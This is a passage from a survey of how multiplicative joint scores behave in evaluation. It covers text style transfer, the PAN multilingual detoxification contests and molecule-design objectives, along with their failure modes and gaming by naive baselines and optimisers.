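|---|---|---|---|---|---|
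| Formality | 0 | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 45.5 |
| Formality | 0.9 | 76.8 | 62.9 | 77.4 | 38.3 |
| Shakespeare and tweets | 0 | 20.3 | 65.0 | 81.1 | 8.7 |
| Shakespeare and tweets | 0.9 | 43.2 | 54.5 | 68.3 | 13.9 |
| Eleven styles | 0 | 40.1 | 67.4 | 78.4 | 19.6 |
| Eleven styles | 0.6 | 48.4 | 63.4 | 71.1 | 20.7 |
| Eleven styles | 0.9 | 55.7 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 15.8 |

On the formality data, the random setting raised style accuracy by 13% but lowered similarity by 13% and fluency by 14%, so the joint score fell. On Shakespeare and tweets, similarity and fluency each fell by about 16%, but style accuracy more than doubled and the joint score rose by 60%. The absolute losses were similar in both cases, but style accuracy was the weak component in the second, partly because the classifier had to choose among eleven styles instead of two. On the full set of eleven styles, the best setting was in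 the middle.

The trade lowered the joint score more when it was based on human judgments than when it was computed automatically. On the formality data, STRAP's random setting lowered the human-judged score from 41.3 to 28.0, a drop of 32%, compared with 16% for the automatic score. On Shakespeare's lines and their modern versions, the drops were 48% and 21%, respectively. The human evaluation did not include the tweets, so it is unclear whether readers would also have found more randomness an improvement there.

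*STEER* (Hallinan, Brahman and colleagues, 2023) reported that its system beat both STRAP and the much larger GPT-3 on an aggregate quality score for the same eleven styles. But when three experts rated a sample of the outputs, they judged GPT-3 significantly better at preserving meaning than either of the smaller systems.

### When the gates are wrong

With a gate, one classifier mistake can erase a sentence's whole score. A perfect rewrite scores zero if the fluency classifier wrongly rejects it, while a garbled rewrite that the classifier wrongly accepts gets full credit for whatever similarity it has.

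Krishna and colleagues used better classifiers than most earlier work. Their style classifier correctly labeled 90.4% of the Shakespeare test sentences, compared with 83.5% for the older kind. For fluency, they replaced perplexity with a classifier trained on sentences that people had marked as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. It classified 89.7% of the human rewrites in the formality data as acceptable but did much worse on unusual styles.

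| Style | Genuine sentences that pass the fluency gate | STRAP's imitations that pass |
|---|---|---|
| English of 1990–2010 | 96.8% | 87.7% |
| Shakespeare | 59.9% | 76.9% |
| Tweets in African American English | 56.4% | 71.6% |
| James Joyce | 48.2% | 79.8% |
| Romantic poetry | 40.2% | 58.9% |

STRAP's figures are for the setting without randomness. A system that wrote Romantic poetry indistinguishable from real examples and fully preserved the meaning could score at most about 40. In the last four rows, the fluency gate accepts the imitation more often than the original, probably because the imitation is closer to standard modern English. An optimiser could therefore raise its score by imitating these styles less thoroughly, as long as the sentences still passed the style gate. The fluency gate also rejects 44% of genuine tweets in African American English, a serious fault in a measure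 of quality.

The fluency gate can determine a ranking almost by itself. Krishna and colleagues also scored the outputs of ten earlier systems on another part of the formality data. The naive system beat two of the ten on style and similarity alone, but it beat eight when the fluency gate was included, even under per-item multiplication. The fluency classifier accepted at most 35% of the outputs from seven of those eight, compared with 91.5% from the naive system, which returns only sentences that people wrote. Much of the rejected output was probably ungrammatical, but a system that does no rewriting should not beat most of the systems that try, and whether it does depends on how far one trusts a single classifier.

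Two studies from 2025 checked the components against human judgment. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha et al., 2025) used outputs from several language models on two tasks, changing a sentence's sentiment and removing toxic language. The table gives correlations with human ratings in English, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Measure | Sentiment | Detoxification |
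|---|---|---|
| Style classifier | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Similarity (cosine) | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Fluency (GPT-2 perplexity) | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Geometric mean of older measures | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| Geometric mean of newer measures | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Overall score from GPT-4 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The geometric mean of the older measures agreed with people's overall judgments less well than the style classifier agreed with their judgments of style. Perplexity varies by large ratios between sentences, so it probably influenced the product too much. Replacing the components improved the agreement considerably, even though they were combined in the same way. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because Mukherjee and colleagues picked the components that correlated best with the same human ratings. Fluency was hard to measure even for GPT-4, whose ratings had a correlation of only 0.16 with people's on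 detoxification. This may be because current models rarely write ungrammatical sentences, so fluency varies little.

Most similarity measures have a different problem. They compare the output with the input, so they count a change of style as a loss of meaning. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) built a test set of 500 rewrites to expose this. For each source sentence, they made one rewrite that changed the style a lot but kept the content, and one that changed the style less but contained an error. For example, the source "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" had to become more positive. The faithful version has the two presidents strengthening "important ties over lunch". The faulty one stays closer to the original wording but has China's president lunching with Brazil's first lady.

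On these rewrites, human ratings of content had a correlation of 0.01 with cosine similarity, 0.11 with BERTScore and −0.17 with BLEU. The language model Llama 3, prompted to rate how well the content survived given the intended style, reached 0.82. BERTScore's correlation was higher on older datasets, averaging 0.69. Pauli and colleagues suggest this was because good outputs in those datasets happened to stay close to their sources.

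A measure like this gives a system a lower similarity score the more thoroughly it changes the style, even if it keeps the content perfectly. The measure itself therefore creates a negative covariance between style and similarity, which lowers the joint score when the two are multiplied sentence by sentence. Neither study tested the exact models used to compute J, but they suggest that an automatic joint score may favour light edits.

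Systems can also game the score easily with light edits. Pauli and colleagues cite earlier work noting that a system can do well by adding a few style words to the unchanged source sentence. Such an output may pass the style check and keep most of its similarity to the source, so multiplying sentence by sentence does not prevent this. This kind of problem is more likely when developers use the evaluation's own classifier while building a system. *SimpleStyle* (2022) reached state-of-the-art results with a very simple system by directly optimising the evaluation metrics, including the style classifier. Its outputs may still have been good, but a high classifier score is weaker evidence of style when the system was selected to score well on that classifier.

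### Joint scores since 2020

Some later evaluations also multiplied scores sentence by sentence, and a detoxification contest used the same formula to rank its entries. Other work still combines averages. *Policy Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (2025), for example, reports geometric and harmonic means of test-set averages. Some systems are trained on a sum of scores instead of a product. The reward in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) is a weighted sum of two style scores and a similarity score.

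Sometimes the style component makes per-item multiplication difficult. *HyperStyler* (Shin, Jeon et al., 2026) studies systems that rewrite one person's posts in another's style, given only a few examples. A single short post gives little evidence of who wrote it, so the standard test measures style over a set of 16 posts. It scores how far the rewritten set has moved away from the original author and how far it has moved towards the target author, then takes the geometric mean of the two scores. The final score is the geometric mean of that result and the average similarity.

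Multiplication still gives a low score to a system that does badly on one component everywhere. On blog posts, one trained system had the highest style scores in the comparison, 0.997 for moving away and 0.255 for moving towards, but its similarity was only 0.014. Its joint score was 0.060, against HyperStyler's 0.489. Shin and colleagues also trained that system on the joint score itself, but no version of the system did best on all the datasets.

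A naive system could probably still do well on this test by copying half of the original author's posts and replacing the other half with posts by the target author. The replacements would move the set's overall style a long way towards the target's, while the copied posts would keep the average similarity up. Multiplying within smaller groups of posts would limit this, but the style measurement would become less reliable as the groups shrank.

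## Text detoxification: a contest ranked by a product score

Text detoxification is a type of style transfer that rewrites an offensive sentence politely while keeping its meaning. For example, "you have proven to be an arse hole" might become "you have proven to be an unpleasant person". A social media platform could use it to suggest milder wording instead of blocking a message.

PAN, a long-running series of text-analysis contests, held a detoxification contest called TextDetox in nine languages in 2024 and 15 in 2025. In both years, the automatic ranking multiplied the component scores for each item. It used the formula that Krishna and colleagues had proposed for style transfer, but with different components.

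### The 2024 score

The first contest, described in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024), drew 31 submissions. Each system rewrote 600 sentences per language. Its score, J, was the product non-toxicity × similarity × fluency, calculated for each sentence and averaged over all sentences.

- Non-toxicity was the probability, according to a classifier, that the output was not toxic. The organisers had trained the classifier on 5,000 sentences per language, half of them toxic.
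- Similarity was the cosine similarity between the input and the output, using LaBSE, a model that represents sentences in many languages as lists of numbers.
- Fluency was the output's chrF score against a human rewrite of the same sentence. This measures fluency only indirectly, since a fluent rewrite gets a low score if its wording differs from the human one.

Teams could see the automatic ranking during the contest, but human judges decided the final one. They rated 100 sentences per language from each of 17 teams, comparing each rewrite with the original. For toxicity, a rewrite got 1 if the judges found the original more offensive, 0.5 if they found neither more offensive, and 0 if they found the rewrite more offensive. They also judged whether the two texts had the same meaning. For fluency, a rewrite got 1 if the judges rated its fluency at least as high as the original's, and 0 otherwise.

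### What copying and deleting scored

The organisers entered four simple systems as baselines. One copied its input, which gave it perfect similarity by definition. Another deleted every word on a list of offensive terms. The third translated the sentence into English, detoxified it and translated it back. The fourth was mT5, a multilingual language model, fine-tuned on 400 example pairs per language. The table gives average scores over the nine languages, with three of the leading teams for comparison.

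| System | Automatic score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.608 | 0.851 |
| SmurfCat | 0.523 | 0.741 |
| nikita.sushko | 0.465 | 0.712 |
| SomethingAwful | 0.431 | 0.774 |
| Fine-tuned mT5 | 0.315 | 0.541 |
| Deletion | 0.302 | 0.560 |
| Translation and back | 0.205 | 0.411 |
| Copying | 0.126 | – |

Copying came last, behind all 31 submissions. Averaging the components would have ranked it much higher, as one team's Chinese entry illustrates. That entry left nearly all its sentences unchanged and scored 0.129 for non-toxicity, 0.999 for similarity and 0.535 for fluency. Its average of 0.554 is higher than the averages of eight of the 14 other teams with published Chinese component scores, including the team that the human judges rated best. Its product score of 0.069 was higher than only one of those 14 teams' scores.

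This entry scored higher on the human scale, where an unchanged sentence gets 0.5 for toxicity because it is exactly as toxic as the original. Its human score of 0.373 put it ahead of four teams.

Copying the input scores above zero on the automatic measure because non-toxicity is a probability rather than a pass-or-fail result. The classifier is never completely certain, so even an obvious insult gets a small non-toxicity score. Copying scored 0.032 in Ukrainian and 0.061 in English, but 0.287 in German and 0.294 in Arabic, which is too high to explain by slight uncertainty. Since no component can exceed 1, the classifier must have given the unchanged German sentences an average non-toxicity of at least 0.287.

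In Amharic, copying scored 0.217, beating 16 of the 31 submissions and the fine-tuned mT5, which scored 0.157. In Arabic, copying narrowly beat a system that had GPT-3.5 write three versions of each sentence and pick the best. That system scored 0.283 in the automatic evaluation but 0.765 with the human judges.

Deletion did even better, beating nine submissions on the automatic score, including one that prompted the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. In the human evaluation, it also overtook the fine-tuned mT5 and beat four of the 15 teams that had entered all nine languages.

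The automatic score was too favourable to deletion in English, where it ranked above the team that the judges rated best.

| English results | Non-toxicity | Similarity | chrF | J | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.662 | 0.956 | 0.691 | 0.447 | 0.470 |
| Team cake | 0.911 | 0.790 | 0.542 | 0.408 | 0.907 |

Team cake prompted a chatbot, Kimi, which reworded sentences more freely. This put it 17% behind on similarity and 22% behind on chrF, enough to cancel its 38% lead in non-toxicity. Similarity and chrF both tend to favour outputs close to the original wording, so the product penalised the rewording twice.

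### How two teams worked on toxicity

Sushko (2024), in *PAN 2024 Multilingual TextDetox*, called non-toxicity "the hardest metric to optimize". Sushko fine-tuned mT0-XL, a multilingual language model, partly on extra data made by having an early version of the model rewrite toxic sentences. If a classifier still found a rewrite toxic, Sushko deleted the listed words and checked again, keeping only the rewrites that passed. The finished model sometimes left in offensive words that could be cut, so Sushko also ran deletion on every output before submitting it. The entry came third in the automatic ranking and fourth with the human judges.

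The SmurfCat team also fine-tuned mT0-XL. According to *SmurfCat at PAN 2024 TextDetox* (Rykov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2024), the model generated ten candidate rewrites of each sentence and kept the five most probable. The team then picked the candidate with the highest product of similarity, measured with LaBSE, and non-toxicity, measured with the organisers' toxicity classifier. The contest score used the same two models but also included chrF, which the teams could not compute because they did not have the human rewrites it requires.

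SmurfCat then used the same product score to train the model further. The team generated candidates for the contest's own test sentences, marked the highest-scoring one as preferred and the others as rejected, and trained the model on these preferences. This raised the average score from 0.515 to 0.523. The two versions took first and second place in the automatic ranking, so Sushko, in third place, was second among the teams.

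### Were these steps gaming?

Dementieva and colleagues noted that some teams had optimised their models for the evaluation metrics, which risked overfitting. The human ranking suggests that these models' rewrites were still good. SmurfCat came second with the judges, and the five teams with the highest automatic scores among the 17 were also the judges' top five, though in a different order.

However, the automatic score overstated SmurfCat's performance relative to SomethingAwful, which used a version of Llama 3 modified not to refuse toxic text. SmurfCat was 21% ahead on the automatic score but 4% behind on the judges' score. The difference comes mostly from toxicity. The classifier gave SmurfCat the higher non-toxicity score in all nine languages, with an average of 0.856 to SomethingAwful's 0.753. The judges gave SmurfCat the higher score in only three languages, and their averages were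 0.894 for SmurfCat and 0.922 for SomethingAwful.

One would expect this from choosing candidates with the contest's own classifier. The best-scoring of five candidates will often be less toxic, but it will also tend to be one whose toxicity the classifier underestimates. The evidence is not conclusive, because the judges did not rate a version of SmurfCat without this selection.

The ranking was least reliable where the classifier was worst. The classifier gave the human rewrites an average non-toxicity of only 0.367 in Hindi and 0.266 in Chinese, while the judges gave them 0.975 and 0.963. In Hindi, SmurfCat got the highest automatic score of any team, 0.355, above the human rewrites' 0.298. The judges placed it seventh, with a score of 0.683, compared with 0.965 for the human rewrites, and found that only 71% of its outputs kept the meaning.

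The classifier's mistakes also affected the training data. Sushko kept an example pair only if the classifier accepted the human rewrite as non-toxic and the two sentences were similar enough. Only 84 of the 400 Chinese pairs passed, too few to train a good model, so the Chinese entry had to rely on deletion. It came third on the automatic score but ninth with the judges, who gave it 0.990 for meaning and only 0.520 for fluency. Deleting words leaves the rest of the sentence matching the human rewrite, so chrF is a poor guide to whether the result is grammatical.

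Optimising against the classifier did not always produce poor rewrites. The team MarSanAI used the organisers' classifier to calculate the reward for reinforcement learning. The judges ranked its English entry third, and 98% of the entry's outputs kept the original meaning.

Filtering candidates and deleting leftover insults look more like improvements than gaming, because most of the outputs satisfied people who did not know the formula. SmurfCat's training on the test sentences is harder to defend because it was aimed directly at the score on those sentences, although it raised the score by less than 0.01.

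### The 2025 revision

The organisers replaced all three components for the second contest, and each new component uses the human rewrite (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*).

Toxicity scores are now relative, so an output gets 0 if the classifier rates it more toxic than the input and 1 if it rates it less toxic than the human rewrite. An output can therefore get full marks without low absolute toxicity, which helps in languages such as Chinese, where the old classifier scored even good rewrites as toxic.

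Similarity became a weighted sum of the output's similarity to the input and its similarity to the human rewrite. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) gives the weights as 0.4 and 0.6, and the contest's figures are consistent with them. In English, the human rewrites had a similarity of 0.820 to the inputs, so a copied input should score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.820 = 0.892, which is what the copying baseline scored.

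For fluency, the organisers replaced chrF with a compressed version of xCOMET, a translation metric from the COMET family. It scores the output using both the input and the human rewrite, so it does not depend on matching characters.

Copying therefore lost its perfect similarity, but its average score on the original nine languages rose from 0.126 to 0.475. The best team scored 0.685. The new toxicity component seems to be the main reason copying's score rose. A copied sentence is never more toxic than its input, so it is not penalized, and copying's toxicity component averaged at least 0.516 in each of the 15 languages. In English, copying scored 0.533 for toxicity, 0.892 for similarity and 0.739 for fluency, and its joint score was 0.353.

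A system that left the toxicity unchanged got about half the maximum score on the toxicity component. This works like the offsets in the first section. Unless an output is more toxic than its input, the toxicity component can change the output's score by only about a factor of two.

The effect was strongest in Amharic, where copying scored 0.461 and beat 10 of the 14 teams in the results, including the overall winner, ducanhhbtt, which scored 0.446. Another team, SVATS, had exactly the same Amharic scores as copying on every component, so it had apparently submitted the sentences unchanged. In the six new languages, copying averaged 0.482 and beat one team. Deletion averaged 0.510 and beat two teams, as well as OpenAI's o3-mini model with a simple prompt, which scored 0.484.

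SmurfCat's 2024 model served as a baseline in 2025. It scored 0.675 on the original languages, and only four teams clearly did better, which suggests that its quality did not depend entirely on the old formula. However, SmurfCat had trained the model on the 2024 test sentences, which the organisers reused in 2025. On the new languages, for which it had no detoxification examples, it scored 0.572, slightly below GPT-4's 0.579.

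### A second ranking by a language model

For the 2025 contest, Dementieva and colleagues replaced human judging with a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on human ratings from earlier contests, which they used to score toxicity and similarity. They also tested several language models as judges of fluency, but none had a correlation above 0.35 with human ratings. For the second ranking, they therefore kept the xCOMET fluency scores and multiplied them by Llama's two scores.

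The same two teams led both rankings. On the original languages, ducanhhbtt and MetaDetox nearly tied on the automatic score, at 0.6852 and 0.6850, and MetaDetox won the judge's ranking by 0.812 to 0.798. But systems that reworded the text freely did much better with the judge than on the automatic score. In English, o3-mini scored 0.688 on the automatic measure, below most of the teams, and 0.893 with the judge, tying for first place. Its automatic similarity score was 0.768, while the judge found that 99.5% of its outputs kept the meaning.

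Copying came last on the original languages in the second ranking, though it still averaged 0.432 because the judge used the 2024 human toxicity scale.

### How well the scores match human judgment

Protasov and colleagues tested the old and new scores against the human ratings from the 2024 contest, which cover about 16,600 outputs from 20 systems in nine languages. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the outputs rank under two scores.

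The old joint score had the lowest correlation with human judgment in all nine languages. The new one had the highest in five: Amharic, Arabic, German, Hindi and Russian. In the other four, the best score was a product of only two components, xCOMET and the new toxicity measure. Protasov and colleagues tried this version because xCOMET already takes meaning into account, so a separate similarity component may count it twice.

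The three replacements did not all help equally.

- For fluency, chrF had a correlation close to zero in five languages, including English and Chinese. The xCOMET models did better, though their agreement with people was still weak in German and Hindi.
- For toxicity, the relative measure beat the old probability in every language except English.
- For similarity, the old comparison with the input alone agreed best with people in five languages. Protasov and colleagues suggest that the judges may have cared more about the original meaning than about matching a particular human rewrite.

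Language models were often better judges than the automatic components, but this depended on which quality was being judged. GPT-4.1 mini did well on toxicity in every language, and the new toxicity measure beat all the language models only in Chinese. On similarity, the weighted measure beat the general-purpose language models in six languages.

The study was unlikely to show that the new score rates copying too highly, because its 20 systems were the 17 teams and three of the baselines, with the copying baseline left out. The human toxicity ratings also give an unchanged sentence half the maximum score, so a measure that does the same would not look wrong against them. A score can match human ratings better on ordinary entries and still be easier to game with an entry that nobody would seriously submit.

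### Different scores called J

Several detoxification papers report a joint score called J, but not all calculate it the same way. Xie, Li and Zhu (2024), in *Learning from Response not Preference*, trained a model to rewrite toxic sentences using only a classifier's verdict on each attempt. They multiplied averages, so their model's J is 0.86 × 0.84 × 0.92, or 0.66, the same as for human rewrites. But for some older systems in their comparison, J does not equal the product of the averages. For DLSM, the product is 0.76 × 0.76 × 0.52, or 0.30, but the table gives 0.25. The older figures probably come from work that multiplied the scores sentence by sentence, so they are not comparable with the new model's.

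The contest has the same inconsistency. The 2024 overview says that the human score uses the same formula as the automatic one, but the published human scores are products of averages. For team cake's English entry, the averages are 0.965, 0.940 and 1.000, and their product is the reported score of 0.907. The human ranking therefore does not show whether a system was polite and faithful on the same sentences. This probably had little effect on most teams' places. On the automatic measure, where both calculations are possible, SmurfCat's English score is 0.602 when calculated sentence by sentence and 0.584 when calculated from averages. But a gap of that size could easily reverse close results, such as second and third place in English, where the human scores were 0.890 and 0.889.

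Scores from the 2024 and 2025 contests are not comparable, even though both contests multiplied the component scores for each item. On the same nine languages and the same test sentences, the human rewrites scored 0.608 in 2024 and 0.854 in 2025 because the components had changed.

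## Molecule design: predicted properties multiplied into one objective

A drug has to bind its target strongly, pass through cell membranes to reach it, and survive long enough in the body to work. Programs that design molecules therefore score each candidate on several properties, and many combine the scores with a geometric mean. This way of combining scores comes from industrial quality control and is much older than these programs.

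### Desirability functions

A desirability function converts a property into a value from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (as good as anyone needs). Harrington introduced the idea in 1965 and combined the values with a geometric mean, so that one very bad property would sink the whole score. His curves approach zero without reaching it. Derringer and Suich gave the method its usual form in 1980, using rubber for tyre treads as their example. For a property where more is better, they chose a lower limit L and a target T, and scored a value y between them as

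d = ((y − L) / (T − L))^r

Below L the desirability is 0, and above T it is 1. The exponent r sets the shape of the curve between L and T. A property that should stay close to an ideal value gets a curve that rises and then falls.

Suppose a chemist scores two candidate drugs on potency, stability and permeability, with r = 1. Potency is on the pIC50 scale, where one extra point means a tenth of the dose has the same effect on the target. Stability is the percentage of the drug left after an hour's exposure to liver enzymes, and permeability is the speed at which the drug crosses a membrane, in millionths of a centimetre per second.

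| Property | L | T | Candidate X | Candidate Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potency | 5 | 9 | 7.8, scores 0.70 | 9.2, scores 1 |
| Stability | 20 | 80 | 56, scores 0.60 | 77, scores 0.95 |
| Permeability | 5 | 25 | 15, scores 0.50 | 4, scores 0 |
| Arithmetic mean | | | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Geometric mean | | | 0.59 | 0 |

Candidate Y barely enters cells, yet it ranks above Candidate X on the arithmetic mean. It is ruled out on the geometric mean, but that depends on the chemist's choice of L, the lower limit for permeability. If L were 3 instead of 5, Candidate Y's geometric mean would be 0.35, still below Candidate X's.

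### A score for drug-likeness

The best-known desirability score in drug research is the quantitative estimate of drug-likeness (QED), which Bickerton and colleagues proposed in 2012. Chemists had mostly relied on pass-or-fail rules, such as a maximum molecular weight of 500. QED instead takes a weighted geometric mean of eight desirability scores, including those for molecular weight, solubility in fat, and the number of chemical groups known to cause problems. *Not Drug-like, but Like Drugs* explains that the curves behind these scores come from histograms of the same properties in existing drugs, so a value that is common among drugs scores high.

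Although QED is a geometric mean, it can still be high when one property is very poor. With equal weights, a molecule that scores 1 on seven properties and 0.05 on the eighth has a geometric mean of 0.69, higher than a molecule that scores 0.65 on all eight. Adding components further reduces the effect of one bad property, as long as its score is not exactly zero. *Challenges in natural product-based drug discovery assisted with in silico-based methods* describes this tolerance as a strength, since QED can identify cases where a usually unfavourable property may be acceptable because the others are close to ideal. For comparison, registered antimalarial drugs had an average QED of 0.602 in *Prioritization of anti-malarial hits from nature*.

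### Products in design benchmarks

*GuacaMol* (Brown, Fiscato and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of benchmarks that many later design programs have used. Twelve of its 20 design tasks combine several scores, ten with a geometric mean and two with an arithmetic mean. Brown and colleagues chose the geometric mean where a molecule had to meet every requirement at least partly.

Deco Hop, one of the two tasks scored by an arithmetic mean, gives substantial credit to molecules unrelated to the task. Two of its four requirements each rule out a certain fragment, and an unrelated molecule will usually meet both, which is already worth 0.5. The best molecules in an existing database scored 0.933 on this task without any design work, compared with 0.259 to 0.839 on the ten tasks scored by a geometric mean.

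A multiplicative score penalizes a molecule only for weakness in the properties it includes. Brown and colleagues checked the top 100 molecules from each task for unstable, reactive or otherwise unsuitable structures, using filters that were not part of the score.

| Method | Total score on 20 tasks | Molecules that passed the filters |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the existing database | 12.1 | 77% |
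| Neural network trained on known molecules (LSTM) | 17.3 | 77% |
| Genetic algorithm on molecular graphs | 18.0 | 40% |

The genetic algorithm, which makes small random changes and keeps the best results, got the highest scores but produced far more dubious molecules. The neural network had learned what ordinary molecules look like before it started optimising, and Brown and colleagues think this is why its molecules passed the quality filters as often as those in the database. The filters are controversial, and a molecule that passes them is not necessarily a good one.

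### Adding one carbon atom

GuacaMol also tests whether a program can produce new molecules that resemble a training set, without aiming for any particular property. It reports five scores from 0 to 1. Validity is the share of outputs that describe a possible molecule, uniqueness penalises repeats, and novelty is the share of molecules that are not in the training set. The other two scores compare the whole set of outputs with known molecules. One uses KL divergence to compare simple properties such as weight, and the other uses the Fréchet ChemNet Distance (FCD) to compare the internal values of a neural network trained on biological activity.

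Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, built a deliberately useless program to test these scores. Their AddCarbon model picks a molecule from the training set, written as a line of text, and inserts the letter C, for carbon, at a random place. For example, this can turn "CCO" (ethanol) into "CCCO" (propanol). If the result is a valid molecule that the training set doesn't contain, AddCarbon returns it.

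The five scores below are from *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, which summarizes that work. GuacaMol does not combine them, but the last column shows what their product would be.

| Model | Validity | Uniqueness | Novelty | KL | FCD | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy training molecules | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.929 | 0 |
| AddCarbon | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.871 | 0.85 |
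| LSTM | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.991 | 0.913 | 0.79 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.870 | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.863 | 0.72 |

On FCD, AddCarbon beat every real design model except the LSTM, and it would beat the LSTM too on the product. Multiplication would eliminate plain copying, which has a novelty of zero, but adding a single atom raises novelty from 0 to 1 and barely lowers the other scores. Using the arithmetic mean instead would not help, since AddCarbon also ranks highest on that. The problem is the novelty score, which counts only exact matches as copies.

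Renz and colleagues recommended testing how much probability a model assigns to real molecules that were not in its training data. AddCarbon's trick does not work on this test, but the test only suits models that assign probabilities. Another option is a stricter novelty score. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, Liu and Liu (2026) suggest also checking whether a molecule's core structure is new and how closely the molecule resembles known drugs. But they point out that a close relative of a known drug can be valuable if it is safer or easier to make, so a high novelty score is not always a good sign.

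### When the search finds a model's mistakes

A program can calculate a molecule's weight exactly, but measuring potency, stability and permeability takes laboratory work, so design programs usually estimate them with models trained on past measurements. These models are least reliable for molecules unlike those in their training data, and a search for high scores can easily produce such molecules.

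Suppose a model predicts that Candidate Y has a permeability of 10 when the true value is 4. The error raises its permeability score from 0 to 0.25 and its geometric mean from 0 to 0.62, which beats Candidate X. Its arithmetic mean rises only from 0.65 to 0.73. A product is most sensitive to its weakest component, so it pushes a search towards fixing a molecule's worst property, but also towards molecules whose worst property the model overestimates.

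Renz and colleagues checked for such errors with three proteins that drugs act on, EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2. For each protein, they split a set of tested molecules in half and trained three classifiers to predict whether a molecule would be active. Each classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and its score was the share of trees that voted "active".

- The optimisation score came from a classifier trained on the first half. The search tried to raise this score.
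- The model control score came from a second classifier trained on the same half, with a different random seed.
- The data control score came from a third classifier, trained on the other half.

If a search finds molecules that are really active, all three scores should rise together. Renz and colleagues ran three search algorithms ten times on each protein, and the optimisation score rose above both control scores in every comparison. The data control score was furthest behind, and in some runs it stalled or fell while the optimisation score kept climbing. Many of the highest-scoring molecules contained reactive groups or long chains that chemists could not realistically make. The test used one predicted property at a time, so it does not measure how much worse the problem gets when several predictions are multiplied, but a product does give the search several models to exploit.

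Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, disputed the explanation. They held back a tenth of each dataset and found that the classifiers disagreed about these ordinary molecules even before any search. The EGFR molecules with the highest optimisation scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data control scores below 0.2. The gap during the searches was no larger than expected from this disagreement. The datasets were small, with 667 to 842 molecules each, and the EGFR set had only 40 active ones.

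They then set up two tasks on which the classifiers agreed. In one, they put similar molecules into both halves of the data, and in the other they made the forests less sensitive to single examples by changing their settings. The gap largely disappeared, but they also started their searches from molecules in the same dataset, while Renz and colleagues had started from a random sample of a much larger database. The searches were therefore less likely to stray, and better agreement between the classifiers may not explain the whole improvement.

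Both accounts imply that a high score from one model overstates a molecule's prospects. The same selection effect probably inflated SmurfCat's toxicity scores in the detoxification contest, and it can occur even when the search behaves normally. The disagreement matters more for the remedy. Renz and colleagues proposed stopping the search when the control scores stop rising, which means withholding data from the main model. Langevin and colleagues objected that small datasets have too little data to withhold any, and put more weight on improving the data and models. Their own results show the limits of that approach, because some searches still produced absurd molecules, with repeated nitrogen rings and sulphur chains, even when all three scores agreed.

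Physics simulations have similar weaknesses. Docking programs estimate how well a molecule fits into a protein. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* (2025) warns that a design program can raise this estimate by attaching long, flexible chains that touch more of the protein. The chains make the molecule harder to produce and less able to cross membranes.

### Setting the reward to zero outside the reliable range

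One fix is to give no reward to molecules whose properties the models cannot predict reliably. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called DyRAMO. For each property, DyRAMO finds the molecule in the model's training data that is most similar to the candidate. Similarity is the number of structural features that two molecules share, divided by the number that at least one of them has. If the similarity reaches a set level for every property, the reward is the weighted geometric mean of the desirabilities. Otherwise, the reward is zero.

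Yoshizawa and colleagues used DyRAMO to design drugs against EGFR, which drives some cancers. The three components were potency (similarity level 0.66), metabolic stability (0.55) and permeability (0.43). Without the gate, the search raised all three predictions but produced molecules far from the training data and unlike any known EGFR drug. With the gate, it found molecules with a predicted pIC50 above 8, many of them built around quinazoline, a ring structure typical of real EGFR drugs.

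In another run, with the approved EGFR drugs removed from the training data, DyRAMO rediscovered one of them, gefitinib. This is good evidence that useful molecules can pass the gate. It is weaker evidence that DyRAMO can find new kinds of drug, because gefitinib could pass only if the data still contained molecules fairly similar to it. No laboratory measurements confirm the predicted properties of the new designs.

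### What the gate costs

The gate rejects molecules that are too unlike the models' training data, whether or not they are any good. If Candidate Y's closest relative in the permeability data has a similarity of 0.30 and the gate's level is 0.43, Candidate Y gets zero, so an error in its predicted permeability can no longer raise its score. But an excellent molecule with a similarity of 0.42 also gets zero. Because the reward is the same at 0.30 and 0.42, it doesn't guide the search from one towards the other.

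Each extra property shrinks the set of molecules the search can reach, because a molecule has to be close to the training data of every model. If chemists measured potency on one family of molecules and permeability on another, there may be no molecule close enough to both datasets at strict levels. Yoshizawa and colleagues made the problem harder by removing 777 molecules that linked the three datasets, and DyRAMO still recovered some known EGFR inhibitors. But when they increased the number of properties from three to 13, most of the levels had to be low, which weakens the protection.

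Nobody can tell in advance which levels will work, so DyRAMO searches for them. It tries a set of levels, runs a complete design process and scores the result:

(geometric mean of the scaled levels) × (average reward of the best 10% of molecules)

With three properties there are 512,000 possible combinations of levels. DyRAMO uses the earlier results to choose the next combination, so a search takes 40 design runs. The outer score is also a product, so although a high predicted potency cannot get a molecule past the gate, DyRAMO can lower the gate if the predicted rewards rise by a larger percentage. Users can limit this by giving a property priority. Giving potency priority raised its average level from 0.53 to 0.63.

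Similarity is also an imperfect guide to reliability. Sometimes a small structural change makes a large difference to a drug's potency, which chemists call an activity cliff. When this happens, the changed molecule is still similar enough to pass the gate, but its predicted potency is badly wrong.

### Softer alternatives in 2026

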